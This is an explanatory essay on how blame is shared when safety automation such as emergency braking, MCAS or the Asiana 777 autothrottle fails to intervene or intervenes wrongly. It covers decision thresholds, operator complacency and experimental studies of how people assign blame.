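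### What US rules require emergency braking to detect

A safety standard can define part of a machine's function before any accident happens. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 U.S. rule, requires systems to detect and react to an imminent crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. The systems must also avoid hitting pedestrians in tests in the dark, because that is when 77% of pedestrian deaths happen.

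According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when one with a pedestrian is, though it need not avoid every such collision. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* adds that the system must give the driver an audible and visual warning before a collision, and must alert her when a malfunction keeps it from meeting the requirements. A driver who has seen that alert can no longer say that she reasonably expected the car to brake.

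The standard's lead-vehicle tests don't cover a truck crossing the road, because the standard defines a lead vehicle as one that faces the same direction and is ahead in the same lane. The standard also doesn't mention cyclists among the things a system must detect, although the chair of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked for cyclists and motorcyclists to be included when NHTSA proposed the rule in 2023.

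Until carmakers have to comply, "automatic emergency braking" on a new American car can refer to systems of very different ability. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of it, largely because 20 manufacturers had promised to fit low-speed systems. But NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, above the speeds the promise covered.

The agency also cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, that emergency braking halves rear-end crashes but reduces pedestrian crashes by only 25 to 27%. These are averages over many cars and conditions, so they don't give the chance that a particular car will stop for a particular person. Still, they show that even on an ordinary road, a driver can be right that her car is supposed to brake for pedestrians but badly wrong to predict that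 it will.

### From a reasonable expectation to blame

When a machine misses an intervention, people who blame the maker or the employer often rely on an argument like this:

1. The operator could reasonably expect the machine to step in when she made this kind of error.
2. The machine could have stepped in, and this would have prevented the harm.
3. Some person or company was responsible for making the expectation true or for correcting it.
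4. That person or company did neither, and had no good excuse.
5. So that person or company deserves some of the blame for the harm.

Each premise can be challenged. A critic of the claim that the expectation was reasonable can reply that a habit doesn't create a duty. Suppose a colleague happens to stand at the end of the aisle every morning and shouts whenever a truck comes too close to someone. The operator may predict that he'll shout tomorrow, but the colleague does nothing wrong by staying at home. If he knows that she has stopped looking because of him, however, he should at least tell her that he won't be there. The same goes for a maker whose data show that drivers rely on a feature well beyond what the manual promises. An expectation that is only a prediction can become a ground for blame when someone knows about it and could easily correct it but doesn't.

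An operator can reasonably expect a machine to intervene even if her job requires her to look. A critic might disagree, but that objection confuses a belief about the machine with permission to stop looking. The forklift operator can be right that the radar will probably brake and still be wrong to reverse while looking at her phone. This argument does not determine her own share of the blame.

Whether the machine should have intervened should be judged by whether a setting that caught this error would have been acceptable over all the manoeuvres the truck makes. It isn't enough that the machine could have stepped in, because engineers could have prevented almost any missed intervention by making the machine more sensitive. A radar that braked for every faint echo would have stopped for the colleague, but it would also have stopped for pallets, puddles and swinging doors.

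The difficulty with the third premise is that the party that creates an expectation may be unable to fulfil it. A dealer who boasts about the radar can't improve it, and the engineers who could may never have heard the boast. But correcting an expectation is usually much easier than fulfilling it. Because the dealer could have described the radar accurately, he is responsible for the operator's belief, even if he isn't responsible for the radar itself.

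On the fourth premise, a single miss is weak evidence of fault. If the best available radar catches nine errors in ten and the maker has clearly told its customers so, the operator alone may be at fault when it misses the tenth. The maker is to blame only if it failed earlier, for example by leaving an avoidable blind spot or writing an unclear manual.

The argument for expecting a machine to intervene is strongest when one party invited the operator to rely on it and could have corrected that reliance, and weakest when the operator simply got used to the machine preventing mistakes.

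### Why a machine should not act on every suspicion

A machine that has to decide whether to brake never knows for certain that the operator has made a mistake. Let p be the probability, given everything its sensors have detected, that she is making an error that will cause harm unless the machine acts. Let C_f be the cost of a wrong intervention and C_m the cost of a missed one. If the machine steps in, it does so needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If it stays passive, the expected cost is p × C_m. Stepping in is better when

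p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The machine should then brake even when it is 98% likely that nothing is wrong. The forklift illustrates what happens when the probability of a collision is below even this low threshold. The table compares four settings of the radar over 10,000 manoeuvres, in which the operator makes ten dangerous errors. The numbers are invented, but any detector has to trade misses against false alarms in this way.

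| Setting | Errors caught | Collisions | Needless stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Cautious | 7 | 3 | 10 | 307 |
| Normal | 9 | 1 | 100 | 199 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The sensitive setting prevents every collision but is still worse overall than the normal one. It adds 400 needless stops and catches one more error, so only about 0.25% of the extra stops are justified, well below the threshold of 1%. A maker that chooses the normal setting therefore has a defensible reason for accepting one collision a year, and this is the best reply to the charge that the radar "could have" braked.

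The sensitive setting would be best if a collision were more than 400 times as bad as a needless stop, and many people would say a crushed leg is far more than 400 times as bad as a jolt. But a needless stop can also throw a raised load onto someone. And at 500 needless stops a year, the operator would have two or three every shift, and if she responded by switching the radar off, all ten collisions would happen.

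The formula assumes, for simplicity, that a correct intervention causes no harm and always works. If it prevents the harm only in a fraction s of cases, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + s × C_m). With s at one half, the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%. As the truck gets closer to the colleague, the sensors collect more evidence that he is in danger, but the truck has less distance in which to stop. Engineers therefore have to choose whether the machine should act early on weak evidence or late with less effect.

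Warnings ease the problem because a needless one does little harm. If that harm is 0.1 units and a warning works half the time, a warning is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.2%. So it makes sense for a machine to warn on a suspicion too weak to justify braking.

### False braking and MCAS

Most wrong interventions on the road are false braking. Truckers told US regulators that guardrails on a curve and shadows from an overpass had set off their emergency brakes, Land Line reports. The complaints about Freightliner trucks don't show how often this happens, because drivers may not report a false stop that hurts nobody. But when a truck stops in a travel lane, as some of those did, the driver behind has no reason to expect it, so a wrong intervention can harm someone who has never heard of the system.

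The American standard tests for false braking in only two situations. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment seller 4activeSystems, lists them as driving over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and passing between two vehicles outside the car's path. Neither test involves a shadow or a curved guardrail, so a car could pass both and still brake needlessly on an ordinary road.

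Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor reading was false, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

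In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators listed several contributing factors. Boeing had let MCAS depend on a single sensor, and the flight manuals gave pilots no guidance about the system. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were also wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines.

The threshold helps to explain what was wrong with the design. The system relied on one sensor, so a broken part could produce what looked like strong evidence of danger during a normal climb. Boeing also underestimated the harm a wrong intervention could do, because it assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. Its redesigned system compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, which makes the evidence more reliable. It also pushes the nose down only once per event, and never so far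 that the pilot can't counter it by pulling on the control column, which makes a wrong intervention less dangerous.

The case also shows that makers have expectations of operators. Boeing had a functional expectation that pilots would deal with the malfunction, since handling malfunctions is part of their job. But it had little reason to predict that they would do so in time, and the manuals did not prepare them. A maker needs evidence that operators can correct the machine's errors before relying on them to do so, just as operators need evidence before relying on the machine.

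### How blame can change the design

The calculation so far counts harm to everyone involved. A maker may weigh errors differently, because it also cares about lawsuits, headlines and sales. If the public and the courts penalise wrong interventions five times as heavily as the harm warrants, the maker acts as if C_f were 5 instead of 1, and its threshold rises to 5/104, or about 4.8%.

When the probability of error is between 1% and 4.8%, the machine now stays passive although stepping in would do less harm. At 3%, the expected harm is 2.97 units if it stays passive and 0.97 if it brakes. The radar settings in the table show the same effect. With needless stops counted at 5 units each, the maker's total is 599 for the normal setting and 347 for the cautious one, so it ships the cautious one. Needless stops fall from 100 to 10, and two more people are hit each year.

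A maker has some reason to fear that its machine will be blamed more for a wrong intervention than for a missed one. The operator has also erred when the machine misses an intervention, and may take much of the blame, but only the machine has erred when it intervenes wrongly. Experiments described later, on how people rate the two kinds of failure, help assess whether this fear is justified.

Heavier blame for wrong interventions may be justified. A needless stop can injure someone who was doing everything right, and it takes control away from an operator who rightly had it. Someone who thinks this is worse than failing to rescue a careless operator can include that judgment in C_f from the start. The 4.8% threshold would then reflect a moral view, not a distortion. But the two extra collisions would still happen, and anyone who defends that view has to accept them.

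Regulation, however, can give a carmaker that designs mainly to pass tests a reason to lower the threshold for braking. The American standard includes many tests that a car fails by hitting something and only two that it fails by braking unnecessarily. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, makes a similar complaint. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story published by Boursorama, reports that the group says the standard would make cars with emergency braking behave unpredictably and erratically. The group considers the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at 62 mph unrealistic and has sued to block the rule.

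The group's complaint is plausible, even though the group has an interest in a weaker rule. A fast car has to start braking further from the obstacle, when the evidence of a coming collision is weaker, and an unexpected stop at 62 mph is more dangerous than one at 20. When NHTSA issued the standard, it pointed out that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided a collision at speeds above those in its earlier test procedures, but it now seems to take the complaint more seriously. According to SlashGear, it has invited evidence on whether unexpected braking poses significant safety risks.

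### How difficulty and novelty change blame

A radar that misses a person in plain view seems to have failed worse than one that misses a person hidden by heavy rain. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) tested whether people make allowances for difficult conditions, and whether they do so for machines as well as human drivers.

Their first study had 198 participants in Britain. Each read six short stories about a driver's mistake and rated from 0 to 100 how much the driver caused the outcome and how much the driver was to blame. Half the groups read about a human driver and half about a self-driving car. In one story, a pedestrian jumped into the road 20 metres ahead in the simple version and 2 metres ahead in the complex one. Participants blamed drivers more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones, and blamed machines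 more than people.

The second study, with 317 participants and five stories, added situations that were novel but not especially complex. In one, a driver failed to stop at a sign that read "TOP" because someone had scratched off the S. In another, a driver swerved into a lamppost to avoid an ostrich, which replaced the deer in the simple version. In the complex version of the stop-sign story, fog hid the intact sign. The average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

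In Franklin and colleagues' study, participants blamed the machine more than the human in both novel and complex situations, while the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The researchers had thought people might excuse machines for novel situations, which are hard for computers, and judge them more harshly for complex ones that call for fast calculation. The overall difference was modest, and when the researchers analyzed the five stories separately, it was statistically significant in only two: the swerve to avoid an animal, and a driver who waited behind a broken-down car instead of overtaking it.

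Participants who read about machines agreed more strongly that they had known a mistake was coming than those who read about human drivers (an average of 5.35 against 5.02 on a seven-point scale). So they predicted more errors from the machine, yet blamed it more. If blame simply followed disappointed predictions, they should have blamed the machine less. One explanation considered in the study is that people hold machines to a higher standard even when they think them less competent. In the terms used above, blame would then follow the functional expectation, not the predictive one.

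The evidence for that explanation is weak. Participants answered the question about expectations only after reading five stories that all ended badly, and their answers accounted for just 1.4% of the variation in blame. Participants who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, which fits the explanation, but trust accounted for only 2.6% of the variation.

The studies also don't cover missed interventions, because every driver in them acts alone. Applying them to a backup requires separating what is difficult for the operator from what is difficult for the machine. A radar may be unaffected by fog that hides a sign from a driver, yet confused by a cardboard box that any driver would recognise. Darkness makes it easier to excuse an operator who misses a colleague, but it doesn't excuse the failure of a sensor designed to work at night. The dark may even be when she can most reasonably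 expect the sensor's help.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 let the aircraft get too low and too slow while approaching San Francisco in clear weather. It hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died. The pilots had expected the autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, to maintain their speed, but it did not, even though nothing was broken.

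NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that the aircraft was too high when the pilot flying, a captain new to the 777, chose an autopilot mode he thought would help it descend. The aircraft began to climb instead, because he had earlier set a higher target altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

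The 777 has a feature that pilots call "wake-up", which switches the autothrottle on if the aircraft gets too slow. Roger Cox, who investigated the operation of the flight for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the feature would have restored the approach speed of 137 knots if it had engaged. But it doesn't work in HOLD mode, an exception Boeing made to give pilots more control when they adjust the thrust by hand. Paradoxically, as Informa Markets points out, the feature protects a pilot who has disconnected the autothrottle completely but not one who has left it connected in HOLD.

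Based on his experience, the pilot's prediction was reasonable. Instructors had demonstrated the wake-up feature to him during simulator training, and he told investigators that he was "astonished" by it. Neither the demonstration nor the training slides covered the exception, and Cox describes Boeing's manual as "less than clear" about it. Many other 777 pilots didn't know about the exception either. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that even a Federal Aviation Administration test pilot who flew the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, said he hadn't understood the feature.

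So the pilot expected the aircraft to intervene, and he had also been invited to rely on it. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, made nearly the same point when the board met. According to the pilots' association AOPA, he thought that the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do, and that the pilot's training "may have misled him".

An Asiana ground instructor had run into the exception himself and warned his students about it, including the accident pilot. That warning makes the pilot's belief less reasonable, but not foolish. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports, citing Cox, that the airline never put the warning into its manuals or asked Boeing about it. A single classroom remark does little to counter a memorable simulator demonstration.

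The expectation also affected where the pilots looked. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, told Rosenkrans that the pilot monitoring the approach failed to notice the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying for at least 24. They believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they attended to other things.

According to AIN's *Asiana Critical Boeing 777s Autothrottle Design* (2014), Asiana criticised the autothrottle's design and argued that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery, while Boeing replied that the crew had had "numerous cues". The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's errors, including inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late attempt to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

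NTSB findings are about causes, not blame, but the division seems right for blame as well. Boeing and Asiana could each have corrected the pilots' belief with a clear paragraph or one more simulator exercise, so the argument from reasonable expectation applies to both. The crew still share the blame, because keeping the aircraft at a safe speed was their job whatever the autothrottle did. The runway was in full view, and 28 seconds passed after the speed fell below 137 knots before one of them advanced the throttles. Cox finds it hard to understand why none of the three acted sooner. The pilots' expectation explains why they weren't watching the speed, and makes them less blameworthy than a crew that had known about the exception and ignored it.

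The exception was a choice about the threshold for intervening. A pilot who holds the thrust levers at idle usually means to, and an autothrottle that pushed them forward again would often be wrong. But the probability of error depends on the situation. A pilot may have a good reason to let the speed fall for a while at cruising altitude, but almost certainly not at 200 feet with the engines at idle and the speed well below what a landing requires. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) notes that the 777's low-speed alert was designed for cruise, and suggests that an alert for the approach may need to account for speed, altitude and the time the engines need to respond.

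## Operator complacency and how far it excuses

The Asiana pilots stopped checking their speed because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. Accident investigators often call a lapse like this complacency, a word that suggests fault. Whether the pilots were at fault depends on how much checking their job required and whether people can keep checking a machine that nearly always works.

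### Complacency and related terms

A forklift operator whose employer has fitted a radar is complacent only if she looks behind her less often than the job demands, and does so because the radar has a good record. Looking less often than she did before the radar was fitted isn't necessarily complacent.

| Term | Meaning | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring too little because the machine usually works | She seldom looks behind her because the radar usually stops the truck |
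| Overtrust | Believing the machine can do more than it can | She thinks the radar detects people who stand still |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's wrong output despite other evidence | The display shows a clear path, so she ignores a colleague's shout |
| Distraction | Attending to something else, for whatever reason | She reads a message |
| Loss of situation awareness | Not knowing what is going on nearby | She has no idea that anyone is in the aisle |
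| Skill loss | Getting worse at a task through lack of practice | She can no longer judge how far the truck needs to stop |

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) defines overtrust as expecting more of a system than it can do. An operator can be complacent without overtrusting the radar, if she knows that it misses one error in ten and still doesn't look behind her. She can overtrust it without being complacent, if she thinks it is perfect but looks behind her out of habit. The difference matters for blame because overtrust is a false belief, which a maker or trainer may have caused.

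*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Nanda Min Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although it had malfunctioned earlier. The robot's guidance is an example of incorrect advice, and a forklift radar that fails to react is an example of missing advice.

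An operator who has watched a machine for years may notice a problem in time but no longer know what to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn to handle a process only through practice and feedback.

The best-known account of complacency explains it by how operators divide their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for her attention. The automated task gets less attention because it seems to look after itself. They found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, a complacent operator needn't be lazy and may be working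 hard on another task.

A driver alone on an empty motorway has nothing else to do, yet her attention can still drift. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. If they are right, she has less attention to give, and telling her to try harder will not help much.

### Whether the word describes a fault

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the design of the system may be at fault. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes them at length in its article *Complacency*. Their objection rests on the idea that people are often right to monitor the most reliable things least.

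Suppose a remote supervisor oversees two self-driving forklifts, one old and one new, and can catch a failure only in the truck he is watching. Over a year, the old truck fails 100 times and the new one fails once. If he divides his time equally, he can expect to catch about half of the 101 failures. If he watches only the old truck, he catches 100 and misses one. So unless a failure of the new truck would do more harm than 100 failures of the old one, the best possible supervisor never watches the new truck. When the new truck hits someone, an investigator who studies only that accident will find that the supervisor wasn't watching, and may call him complacent.

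The example shows that investigators have to decide how much monitoring was enough without using the accident as evidence. They may still find that an operator was complacent. For the forklift operator in the seat, OSHA already sets a standard by requiring her to look in the direction of travel. Nothing else in her job competes for her attention while she reverses, so if she was reading her phone, she can't claim that she was dividing her attention sensibly.

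Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise the concept of complacency more generally. It is their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted without testing. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it far too widely.

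In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Sidney Dekker repeats John Flach's point about circular explanations, in which an operator lost situation awareness because she was complacent, and we know that she was complacent because she lost situation awareness. Dekker thinks that "loss of situation awareness" describes only the gap between what the operator knew then and what others know now. He mentions a case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, keeps the concept but holds that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

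The charge of circularity is fair for many accident reports. Aerossurance notes that British rail investigators classified accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. A label that fits three-quarters of all cases explains little about any one of them. But the concept itself isn't circular, because researchers can record where people look without waiting for a crash. If drivers looked at the road as much after a month with automation as on the first day, that would be evidence against the claim that automation had made them complacent.

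Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones proposes replacing the word "complacency" with the questions of whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. The answers help in assigning blame. In a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015, a rail team walked back along a line that was open to trains. They had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again. The team called this complacency, but their description suggests they had misjudged the risk. A team that expected a train and walked on regardless would deserve more blame.

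### How much carelessness a good backup can hide

In the forklift example, the radar catches nine errors in ten and so cuts the operator's collisions from ten a year to one. The number of collisions is

collisions = errors × (1 − share caught)

With the radar on, she would have to make 100 errors instead of 10 to get back to 10 collisions, so her error rate can rise tenfold before the radar's benefit disappears. In general, the error rate can rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − share caught). The factor is 2 for a device that catches half of all errors but only 1.33 for one that catches a quarter, so a fairly small loss of care would cancel the second device's benefit.

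A tenfold rise seems unlikely, but smaller rises also injure people. If her errors triple to 30 a year, the radar stops 27 and she hits three people. That is seven fewer than before the employer bought the radar, but two more than if she had kept her old habits. The employer can truthfully say that the radar has made the warehouse safer, but that does not answer the complaint of the two people who would not have been hit if she had kept looking behind her.

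The factor of ten also depends on the radar catching her new errors as reliably as her old ones, and it may not. If she stops looking altogether, more of her errors will involve colleagues who are standing still, and some radars ignore them. If the radar catches only half of the extra errors, 18 extra errors lead to nine extra collisions and bring the total back to ten, though her error rate has risen less than threefold, from 10 to 28.

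Her worse habits stay hidden as long as the radar works. If her errors have tripled and she borrows an older truck without radar, she will hit people at three times the rate she did before she had radar. The employer could notice the change much earlier from a log of the radar's stops, which would show 27 a year where there used to be nine. An employer that keeps such a log but never reads it can't easily claim that nobody could have known.

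### Attention over weeks of use

Most of the measurements come from cars with partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) lent volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

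In a later study, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The researchers divided them into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. Two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that people in the third group may have become comfortable with the system sooner because they did a lot of their driving on roads where it works well.

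These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because drivers choose when to switch the automation on and may choose easy stretches of road where they would have looked away more anyway. But that can't easily explain why the same drivers became more distracted over the weeks.

Nkusi and colleagues studied what happens when the automation then fails. In a driving simulator in Munich, 45 people made the same city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. The car steered, braked and obeyed traffic lights automatically. A camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for too long, in line with current European rules. For 22 participants, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23, it also reached announced limits, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and prompted the driver to take over.

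Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a construction barrier in its lane. It gave no warning, and the display still showed the automation as active. Drivers could first notice the failure at a 10 km/h speed limit sign. From there, the car took 5.8 seconds to reach the barrier at 30 km/h. Of the 22 drivers who had experienced only perfect automation, 19 didn't intervene until after the sign. Eight of those came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, a margin that researchers treat as critical, and two of the 22 hit the barrier.

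These drivers had more trust before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They consistently spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road, but their individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though the researchers didn't test that change statistically. The glances got shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because the drivers expected something to happen in the last session.

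The results are alarming, as Nkusi and colleagues say, but they don't prove that repeated use caused the late reactions. Every driver met the failure on the fifth drive, so nobody knows how they would have reacted on the first. The researchers also put a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach and asked participants to make the journey as comfortable as possible, although they reminded everyone before each drive to monitor the system. Most participants were young men.

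Takeover time, the time a driver needs to take back control, is hard to interpret by itself because a hand on the wheel doesn't mean that she understands the situation. In Nkusi and colleagues' study, the car gave the driver 4 seconds' notice when it reached an announced limit. At 50 km/h, she has about 56 metres in which to look up, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. Her steering may also get worse. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering swerved further off line and had less time to spare before a collision. One explanation is that a driver's gaze normally guides her hands, and this link breaks down while the machine steers.

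There is much less direct evidence on whether drivers adapt to emergency braking. The estimates NHTSA cites, such as the halving of rear-end crashes, compare cars in ordinary use, so they already include the effects of any extra carelessness. Adaptation has therefore not cancelled the benefit, but it may have reduced it. Crashes would halve if the brakes prevented half of them and drivers stayed as careful as before, but also if the brakes prevented 60% and drivers made 25% more errors. Large adaptation seems less likely than with partial automation, because automatic steering lets a driver look away safely hundreds of times an hour, while many drivers go years without an emergency stop.

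### Inability, earlier choices and foreseeable lapses

Suppose two people drive the same model of car with partial automation on. One reads messages on her phone. The other keeps her eyes on the road, but after half an hour her mind wanders. Each car steers towards a barrier without warning, and neither driver reacts in time.

A common principle is that people don't deserve blame for what they couldn't avoid. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) counts someone as able to take control only if she has the competence, skill and opportunity to perceive the danger, choose an action and carry it out. By that test, neither driver could have avoided the crash once the car began to turn, so the principle seems to excuse both.

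This reasoning must be incomplete, because it would also excuse a drunk driver who braked too late. Philosophers usually answer with what they call tracing. If someone can't avoid harm because of something she freely did earlier, and she could have foreseen the risk, we can trace the blame back to that choice. The drunk driver chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the driver with the phone chose to pick it up, and almost everyone knows that this is dangerous.

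Tracing works much less well for the daydreamer, because she never decided to stop paying attention. One could trace her lapse back to the moment she switched the automation on, but the maker sells the system to be used, and the law allows her to use it. If switching it on were enough, every user whose mind wandered would be as blameworthy as one who watched films. She may not have foreseen the risk either, since Beckers and colleagues note that drivers are often unaware of how automation affects their ability to take over. Her case changes if she had already caught herself drifting twice on the same journey, because she then had some notice and could have switched the automation off or taken a break.

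Boredom can make an operator more likely to pick up a phone, but the operator can still choose not to. Htin argues that the brain disengages and looks for stimulation when it has to watch a reliable system passively. He uses this to explain why the safety driver in a self-driving Uber test car was streaming a television programme when the car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. But in one of the IIHS studies, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, and the car locked drivers out of the automation 16 times for ignoring its alerts. One driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts. If boredom left people no choice, we would expect the lockouts to be spread more evenly.

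The lapse may also be someone else's fault. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate an irony that Bainbridge noticed in the 1980s. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it more reliably than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. A maker that does this can foresee that attention will lapse, even if it can't foresee whose or when. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from abuse by designers, which covers automating a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

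Foreseeing a lapse can't be enough for blame, because the maker of a kitchen knife also foresees that people will cut themselves. The carmaker differs because its product helps to cause the inattention, by taking away the activity that kept the driver alert, and because it can often counter that inattention at a reasonable price. Htin proposes that the law should treat an organisation as negligent if it relies on a human overseer without designing the work around human limits. He uses a formula from American negligence law, under which a party is at fault if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

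If the forklift operator's errors have tripled, she causes two extra collisions a year. Each collision counts as 99 units of harm, as before, so the expected loss is 198 units a year. If an hour a month spent reading the radar's log and talking to her would prevent those collisions, then under the formula the employer is at fault for not doing so when the burden is less than 198 units a year. The employer's fault doesn't reduce her own for reading her phone, since either of them could have prevented the harm.

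Htin goes further and says that a regulator that requires a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to fail. The human then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for the design. But people can sometimes do a task that they can't do reliably. In Nkusi and colleagues' first group, 14 of 22 drivers dealt with the silent failure without coming within 1.5 seconds of the barrier. So the difficulty is a reason to blame a driver less, but it doesn't excuse her completely.

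So the driver with the phone deserves substantial blame, and the maker may deserve some too if it made such behaviour easy. The daydreamer deserves little unless she ignored signs that her attention was failing. If anyone is seriously at fault for her crash, it is more likely a company that knew drivers' minds would wander and relied on their attention anyway.

### How people judge a driver who could not react

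Beckers and colleagues tested whether the public makes allowances of this kind. They recruited 250 people with driving licences online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Participants' median age was 25. Each read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it didn't recognise and signalled for her to take over immediately. She failed to, and it crashed. The stories differed only in how she behaved before the signal.

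| Story | What Robyn was doing | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Supervising the car and watching the road | – |
| Short, chosen | Looking for a podcast on the car's screen | Seconds |
| Short, not chosen | Wondering what to have for dinner | Seconds |
| Long, chosen | Reading news articles on the car's screen | Minutes |
| Long, not chosen | Daydreaming about holiday plans | Minutes |

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was of the situation and how able she was to take control and deal with it. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident, and explained their answers. The published regression equations imply roughly these averages for Robyn:

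| Robyn's state | Awareness | Ability to take control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Distracted for seconds | 38 | 45 | 82 |
| Distracted for minutes | 31 | 37 | 90 |

Participants understood that a distracted driver is less able to react. They still held her more responsible than the attentive driver, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Responsibility did not differ significantly between drivers distracted for seconds and those distracted for minutes. Once the researchers controlled for distraction, participants who thought the driver was less able to react didn't hold her less responsible.

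Whether Robyn had chosen the distraction also made no significant difference: participants held her about as responsible when her mind had wandered as when she was reading the news. They did not shift responsibility to anyone else when she was less able to react. In the fitted model, the car's responsibility score was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56.

Beckers and colleagues call this mismatch a culpability gap, in which the driver receives most of the blame although she may not deserve it, given how little she could do. They adopt the principle, from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, that a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the system. Most of the ratings for distracted drivers violated this principle.

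That principle is too simple for the stories in which Robyn chose the distraction. A participant who thinks "she couldn't react, but only because she was reading the news" isn't mistaken to trace the blame to an earlier choice. Participants reasoned this way in many of their written explanations, saying that Robyn should have been supervising, that she had chosen to use such a car, and that the manual contained instructions on what to do. The result is harder to defend for the daydreamer, who made no comparable choice. Yet participants gave similar reasons in both cases, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that some never noticed the difference.

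The researchers asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word open to its legal, causal and moral meanings as well as to the duties of a role. Someone who gave Robyn 90 may have meant only that supervising the car was her job, or that the law would hold her liable. The study therefore suggests that people don't spontaneously treat reduced ability as an excuse, but it doesn't establish that they thought a daydreamer was morally as bad as a driver who reads the news.

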